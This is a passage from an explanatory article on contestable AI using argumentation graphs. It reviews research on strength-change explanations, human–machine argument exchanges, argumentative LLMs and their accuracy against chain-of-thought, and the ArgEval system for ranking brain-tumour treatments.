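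Other searches change the base scores. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for changes that put certain arguments in a desired order of final strength, such as "accept the application" above "reject it". The user specifies which arguments' scores may change, and the best explanation has the smallest total change. The paper acknowledges funding from a Swedish research programme, not from ADIX.

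The smallest change that would reverse a decision may have little to do with the complaint. In the original loan graph, the smallest change that reaches the threshold is to raise the claim's base score from 0.5 to about 0.59. Weakening the career breaks argument enough would take a change of 0.15. The applicant complained about parental leave, but a higher base score for the claim would make the bank more willing to lend to everybody. The result therefore depends heavily on who decides which arguments may change.

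Kampik and colleagues tested their search on random graphs shaped like neural networks, with 59 to 104 arguments and either three or eight outputs to put in order. They generated 100 graphs for each of four layouts. The share of graphs for which the search found a solution was:

| Arguments that could change | Three outputs | Eight outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 99–100% |
| Middle layers only | 83–87% | 24–33% |
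| First layer only | 0–3% | 0% |

Success is easy when every base score can change, because the search can give the outputs scores in the desired order and set all the others to 0. The results for the first layer are the most relevant to an applicant, since that layer represents the inputs, such as facts about the applicant's work history. Correcting those facts alone would rarely have produced the desired order. Some of the failures may be due to the search, though, because it stopped after 100 rounds and can get stuck before finding a solution that exists. Both papers leave real applications to future work.

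### Trading arguments

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes how a person and a machine could argue about an output. Each has a private argument graph, with its own base scores and gradual semantics. They disagree if the claim's strength is above 0.5 in one graph but not in the other. They take turns adding attacks or supports to a shared graph. Each side must add the other's arguments to its private graph, but chooses what base scores to give them. The exchange succeeds when both sides reach the same stance on the claim.

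In one of the paper's examples, the machine rates a claim at 0.336 and the person rates it at 0.712. The person has two possible replies. One, with a strength of 0.6, attacks the machine's main objection but raises the machine's rating only to 0.42. The other, with a strength of 0.5, supports an argument for the claim and raises the machine's rating to 0.546, which ends the disagreement. How well a reply works therefore depends on its position in the graph as well as its strength.

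The researchers tested the exchanges only in simulation. They generated random graphs of 30 arguments, gave the simulated person and machine 15 each, and ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting. To model confirmation bias, they lowered the base scores that the simulated person gave to new arguments. When the machine presented up to four reasons at once and the person never replied, much as in a static explanation, the two reached agreement in 8.6% of cases. When they took turns and the machine gave its strongest available argument each time, the figure rose to 18.8%, even though the machine gave every new argument from the person a base score of 0.

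Agreement became more common when the machine gave the person's arguments more credit, mostly because the machine changed its stance. The two sides agreed in 42.2% of cases when each new argument had a base score of 0.5, and in 55.5% when it had a base score of 1. The machine's original stance prevailed in 79% of resolved disagreements when new arguments had a base score of 0, but in only 20% when they had a base score of 1. Rago and colleagues call the most credulous machines naive. Because the arguments were random, there was no correct answer, so the simulation cannot show whether the two sides agreed on the right thing.

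The set-up also assumes, generously, that both sides are truthful and that, if they both know two arguments, they agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. But a real dispute over a loan could be about whether parental leave has any bearing on continuous employment.

### Who decides whether a challenge succeeds

All of these methods need someone to decide how strong a reply is. If the bank had given the parental-leave reply a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the claim would have reached only about 0.47 and the refusal would have stood. The bank, whose decision is being challenged, is the obvious candidate to set that number. Rago and colleagues gave every reply from the person the same base score, which they describe as a restrictive starting point. They suggest that a machine might give less weight to replies from people with insufficient expertise, but that could easily work against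 ordinary applicants with a good case.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the former for contestability. Under this standard, less would depend on the graph's score. A bank could let any credible reply trigger a review by a person, even if the score were still against the applicant.

People who challenge a system can also be wrong or dishonest. An applicant might invent the parental leave, and a group of users might share a prejudice. According to the progress report on CORDIS, the team envisaged building wrappers from the argument graphs and putting people's corrections there instead of in the model, partly because feedback may contain biases and errors. Data analysts may need to step in and limit the effect of such feedback. The wrapper could also show them how to improve the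 model.

In the loan example, a wrapper could store the reply about parental leave and apply it to later applicants in the same position. If the reply was mistaken, analysts could remove it without retraining anything. However, the fault would stay in the model and still affect anyone who used it without the wrapper. The plan also leaves the final decision to analysts, who would presumably work for the institution whose decision is being contested.

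People affected by an AI decision may not know enough to challenge it. Huang and Grote show this with counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Many such statements can be true of the same decision, and the ones that help with recourse seldom expose a wrong. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that another year of experience would have secured the job, without mentioning that being white would have done so too. Ruling out discrimination also means checking combinations of features, since a system might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. With five suspect features, there are 31 combinations to check.

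Even the right counterfactual may be useless without background knowledge. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. This is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To contest the prediction, he would have to know how diet, iron, fatigue and thalassemia are connected.

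Huang and Grote's critique is not about ADIX, and an argument graph would avoid part of the problem. A faithful graph might show Yaojun the step from a vegan diet to low iron, giving him something specific to dispute, but he would still have to recognise that the step does not apply to him. Searches for new weights or base scores have the same weakness as counterfactual explanations, because many different changes can produce the desired result and someone has to choose among them.

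As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from case workers who know the law, the statistics and the subject. They would limit the questions because too many answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers cost money, and the arrangement may conflict with business secrecy. It could also help people game the system, and those who are already privileged would find that easiest. An applicant with an argument graph might need a case worker too, and simulations without human participants cannot show whether they would.

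## Language models that argue for and against a claim

SpArX cannot turn a large language model into a readable graph, so Toni's group tried having the model write the graph. Freedman and colleagues call the method argumentative large language models, or ArgLLMs. Given a claim, an ArgLLM returns a verdict and the arguments and scores that produced it.

### From a claim to a verdict

A language model starts by writing arguments for and against the claim. If the claim is that milk is good for a cough, a supporting argument might be that milk is a traditional remedy, and an attacking argument might be that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. The model can also write arguments for and against each of these, which adds a second layer to the graph. A language model then gives each argument a base score in response to a prompt. Finally, a short program applies DF-QuAD, without using a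 language model, and labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

In one of the paper's examples, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. The claim's base score must have been about 0.71, since a neutral 0.5 would have produced a final score of only 0.575. Most of the claim's strength therefore came from the base score the model assigned it, and the graph includes no reason for that score.

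The usual way to make a language model show its reasoning is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for intermediate steps before the answer. The model generates both as text, and the answer need not follow from the steps and can depend on something missing from them. In an ArgLLM, the arguments and scores determine the verdict.

### What a challenge is guaranteed to do

Because the calculation is separate from the language model, Freedman and colleagues can prove how a correction will affect the result. They define two properties, both of which DF-QuAD has. Under base score contestability, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it. An argument that attacks an attacker counts as being on the claim's side. Under argument relation contestability, adding an argument on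 the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding one on the other side never increases it.

The properties guarantee the direction of any change in the claim's strength, but under DF-QuAD the strength may not change at all, because DF-QuAD ignores further attackers once one has full strength. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of the properties, which require the strength to change. Neither semantics distinguishes good corrections from bad ones.

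Freedman and colleagues give an example of a successful challenge to an ArgLLM that had wrongly labelled a claim false. The argument against the claim had a score of 0.9 but contained a fallacy. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true. Pointing out the same fallacy to a chatbot may also produce the right answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Tests on 1,500 claims

The main experiments used three sets of 500 claims, with half the claims in each set true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim contains claims that take several steps of reasoning to judge, and MedClaim is based on medical exam questions. Freedman and colleagues made the sets from existing question-and-answer datasets, using language models to rewrite the questions as statements and checking the results by hand.

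The experiments covered four variants of the method. The graph had either one layer, with one argument on each side, or two layers, with six arguments in all. The claim started either at a neutral 0.5 or at a base score from the model. The three baselines were asking the model whether the claim was true, asking for its confidence from 0 to 100, and using chain-of-thought prompting.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven main models, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column gives results from an extra test on MedClaim with GPT-4o, a larger model.

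| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% | 85% |
| Stated confidence | 72% | 65% | 59% | 82% |
| Chain-of-thought | 74% | 68% | 62% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, one layer | 67% | 60% | 55% | 74% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, two layers | 67% | 61% | 56% | 76% |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, one layer | 74% | 66% | 58% | 83% |
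| ArgLLM, scored claim, two layers | 73% | 65% | 58% | 80% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought, which is roughly true of the variants in which the model scores the claim. But the arguments seem to add little to these variants' accuracy. The variants start from nearly the same score as the stated-confidence baseline, and their accuracy across the three datasets is 66.0% and 65.4%, compared with the baseline's 65.7%. When the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone determine the result, accuracy falls to 60.4% with one layer and 61.6% with two.

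This matters for the explanation as well as for accuracy. A claim that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.5 unless the attacking side leads by more than 0.44, so in many cases the arguments in the graph could hardly have changed the verdict. With the neutral start, the graph does contain the reasons for the verdict, but accuracy is several percentage points lower.

### Better scores

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more sophisticated way of scoring arguments would help. It compared asking the language model for a score with three methods that generate ten samples and measure how much the samples agree. Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning, while Eccentricity and LUQ use a separate model to judge whether samples imply or contradict one another.

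Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and ArgLLM variant, and was never significantly worse than the best method. Its largest lead over the runner-up was 13 percentage points, and its largest deficit was 2.8. LUQ was best or tied for best in ten combinations. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on fairly small models. They also had to convert the other methods' raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1, which probably put those methods at a disadvantage.

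Their results also show how much the claim's own score matters. On TruthfulClaim, Gemma 2, a small Google model, reached an accuracy of 52%, barely better than chance, when the verdict depended only on argument scores from semantic entropy. Accuracy was 75% when Gemma 2 also scored the claim, slightly above the 73% achieved with directly prompted argument scores. An ArgLLM can evidently reach a respectable accuracy even when its argument scores are close to useless.

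Researchers outside Toni's group have tried to improve the scores by separating the model that writes the arguments from the one that judges them. In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), at the American bank Capital One and the Stevens Institute of Technology, argue that a model will tend to favour its own arguments, and that scores given to arguments in isolation are hard to compare. In their method, Adaptive Reasoning Trees (ART), a judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one and picks the more persuasive. A statistical model for ranking competitors converts the results into relative strengths. ART averages these with the ordinary base scores, then calculates the verdict using a method similar to DF-QuAD.

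With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ART was more accurate than an ArgLLM in 14 of 15 comparisons. But when that model also wrote the arguments, plain prompts beat both methods:

| Dataset | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedClaim | 76.0% | 74.3% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| StrategyQA | 81.0% | 82.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 83.6% | 68.4% | 79.4% |

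Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that larger models make good use of step-by-step reasoning and that the extra arguments add noise. ART looks better when smaller models write the arguments, often beating plain prompts to the same small model. But in those tests the much larger Llama model was still the judge, and it would have been more accurate if asked about the claim directly.

When scoring arguments, *ARGORA* (2026) averages separate marks for relevance, evidence and logic, and keeps base scores strictly between 0 and 1 because extreme scores can outweigh the rest of the graph. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* trains the models that write and score the arguments, whereas ArgLLMs rely on prompts alone.

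All the models in the original ArgLLM tests are now old, and most were small even then. Results on *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, suggest that larger models are generally better at handling arguments, so a current model might well write and score them better. But better models also answer more accurately when asked directly, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were both less accurate as ArgLLMs than when asked directly. No ArgLLM results with a leading model from 2026 appear to be public.

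### Legal questions and a public app

Lindsay, Toni and colleagues applied ArgLLMs to law in *Argumentative LLMs for Legal Information Entailment* (2025). They used two tasks from COLIEE, an annual competition in processing legal texts: deciding whether given articles of a statute imply a legal statement, and deciding whether the facts of a tort case imply that the judge found a tort. In both tasks, ArgLLMs were more accurate than over half of the official entries and about as accurate as chain-of-thought.

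Legal experts also reviewed 20 explanations from the statute task. In 17, they found the arguments on the correct side sound and faithful to the legal context. This figure does not cover arguments on the wrong side, the ones a lawyer would most need to catch.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web application that lets people challenge arguments themselves. Users type a yes-or-no question or a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and see the graph beside the chat. They can move a slider to change an argument's base score, add an argument, or upload PDF documents for the model to draw on. The app then recalculates the answer. It works only with OpenAI models, and users need an access key for them.

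The app limits graphs to two layers to avoid overloading people, but a graph still has 73 boxes at the widest setting, with four supporters and four attackers for every argument. Users can also choose among three gradual semantics. This choice can reverse the answer, though few users are likely to know that. The paper reports no user study, so it is unclear how well people find mistakes with the app.

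### From one claim to many options

An ArgLLM evaluates one claim at a time. A correction applies only to that case, so if the same faulty argument appears for the next patient or applicant, someone has to correct it again. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval to deal with both limits and tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

ArgEval does most of its processing before it receives a patient's details. A language model reads clinical guidelines and compiles a structured list of treatments. For each treatment, it writes a general argument graph with base scores and a condition for when each argument applies. For instance, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard 100-point scale of everyday functioning.

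The language model extracts the relevant facts, such as age and tumour location, from a patient's description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, along with anything attached to them. DF-QuAD then calculates a final strength for each treatment, and ArgEval ranks the treatments by strength.

The test used four guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. An oncologist helped write the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. The main measure was the share of the 3,240 labels that a method's scores matched. This measure is lenient because the accepted score ranges overlap: 0.5 to 1 for recommended, 0.25 to 0.75 for maybe recommended,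 and 0 to 0.5 for not recommended.

There were two baselines. One asked the language model directly for a score, with the patient's description and the relevant guideline passages in the prompt. The other, ArgLLMs-O, used the same information to build a new argument graph for every patient and treatment. The ranges below cover all the variants that Dejl and colleagues tried:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
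|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs-O, four variants | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval, eight variants | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

Dejl and colleagues call ArgEval competitive, which is fair for its best variants, but it is hard to know in advance which variant to use. The variant that did best with Qwen3-30B matched only 70.1% of labels when run with gpt-oss-20b, and the one that did best with gpt-oss-20b matched 78.9% when run with Qwen3-30B. Variants in which the model scored the treatment itself did especially badly, probably because a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient.

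ArgEval needs much less computation because it builds each graph once and reuses it. Even the variant that generated the most text produced less than half as much as direct scoring and less than an eighth as much as ArgLLMs-O.

### Correcting one case to improve others

Reusing the graphs also lets a correction for one patient carry over to others. Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if a challenge to one case can improve its performance on others. They demonstrated this with a variant of ArgEval whose performance was middling, matching 80.1% of labels. For one patient, it had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable chemotherapy drug.

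In the graph for the high dose, four supporting arguments outweighed two attacking arguments based on the correct point that a lower dose is usually better for elderly patients. The researchers raised the attackers' base scores slightly and lowered the supporters', just enough to bring the treatment below 0.5. For surgery, the graph contained the right opposing arguments, but the language model had not identified them as applying to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract, so that it would apply those arguments.

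After these changes, the share of matching labels across all 360 patients rose to 87.84%, slightly above the 87.75% for direct scoring with the same model. The rise amounts to about 250 more matching labels. It was this large partly because a third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so fixing that mistake could affect 120 of them. In a real clinic, where cases vary more, one correction would probably help a smaller share of patients.

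Rewording the descriptions also changed the language model's instructions. Adding a similar sentence to the prompt for direct scoring might have improved decisions about other patients too, but Dejl and colleagues do not report that comparison. A mistaken correction would affect just as many decisions as a good one. The paper's definition requires only that a challenge can improve other decisions, so someone still has to check that it does.

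### An open calculation with opaque inputs

The main objection to all these systems is that the graph explains only the final calculation. It shows how scores of 0.85 and 0.70 affect a claim, but not why the language model gave those scores or wrote those arguments. If a model tends to write weak arguments for one side, the graph will show a weak case for that side without indicating that a stronger one exists.

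Freedman and colleagues do not claim to explain how the language model works internally. They compare an ArgLLM to a decision tree, whose rules faithfully explain its decisions regardless of how it got those rules. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) make a more practical case in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, a position paper that Toni co-wrote. If the language model only proposes arguments and a separate program evaluates them, a person can correct an argument and be sure that the correction enters the calculation. In their example, a system recommends a drug, a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe, and the program recalculates the recommendation. They also want each argument to link to the passage it came from, so that people can spot invented evidence.

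The ArgEval case study supports this argument. The graphs let the researchers trace one bad ranking to two faults, and both repairs worked. A single score from the language model would have shown neither fault. But the researchers already knew the right answers and understood the system well, so the study cannot show that a doctor would have found the same faults.

Systems differ on who sets the score of a correction. In ArgLLM-App, users can set scores themselves. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a similar system for checking AI-written descriptions of data, which gives a base score of 0.85 to every argument a human reviewer adds. This prevents the model from giving the reviewer's arguments a low base score, but a careless objection gets the same weight as a careful one. In the current version, the agent that writes an argument also scores it, so the paper suggests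 using a separate model for scoring.

Missing arguments are harder to deal with than bad ones. A doctor can lower the score of an argument that looks wrong, but has to think of a missing one without the system's help. A doctor who knows the subject well enough to do that may not need the system. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without them, and no experiment so far has timed people inspecting and correcting them.
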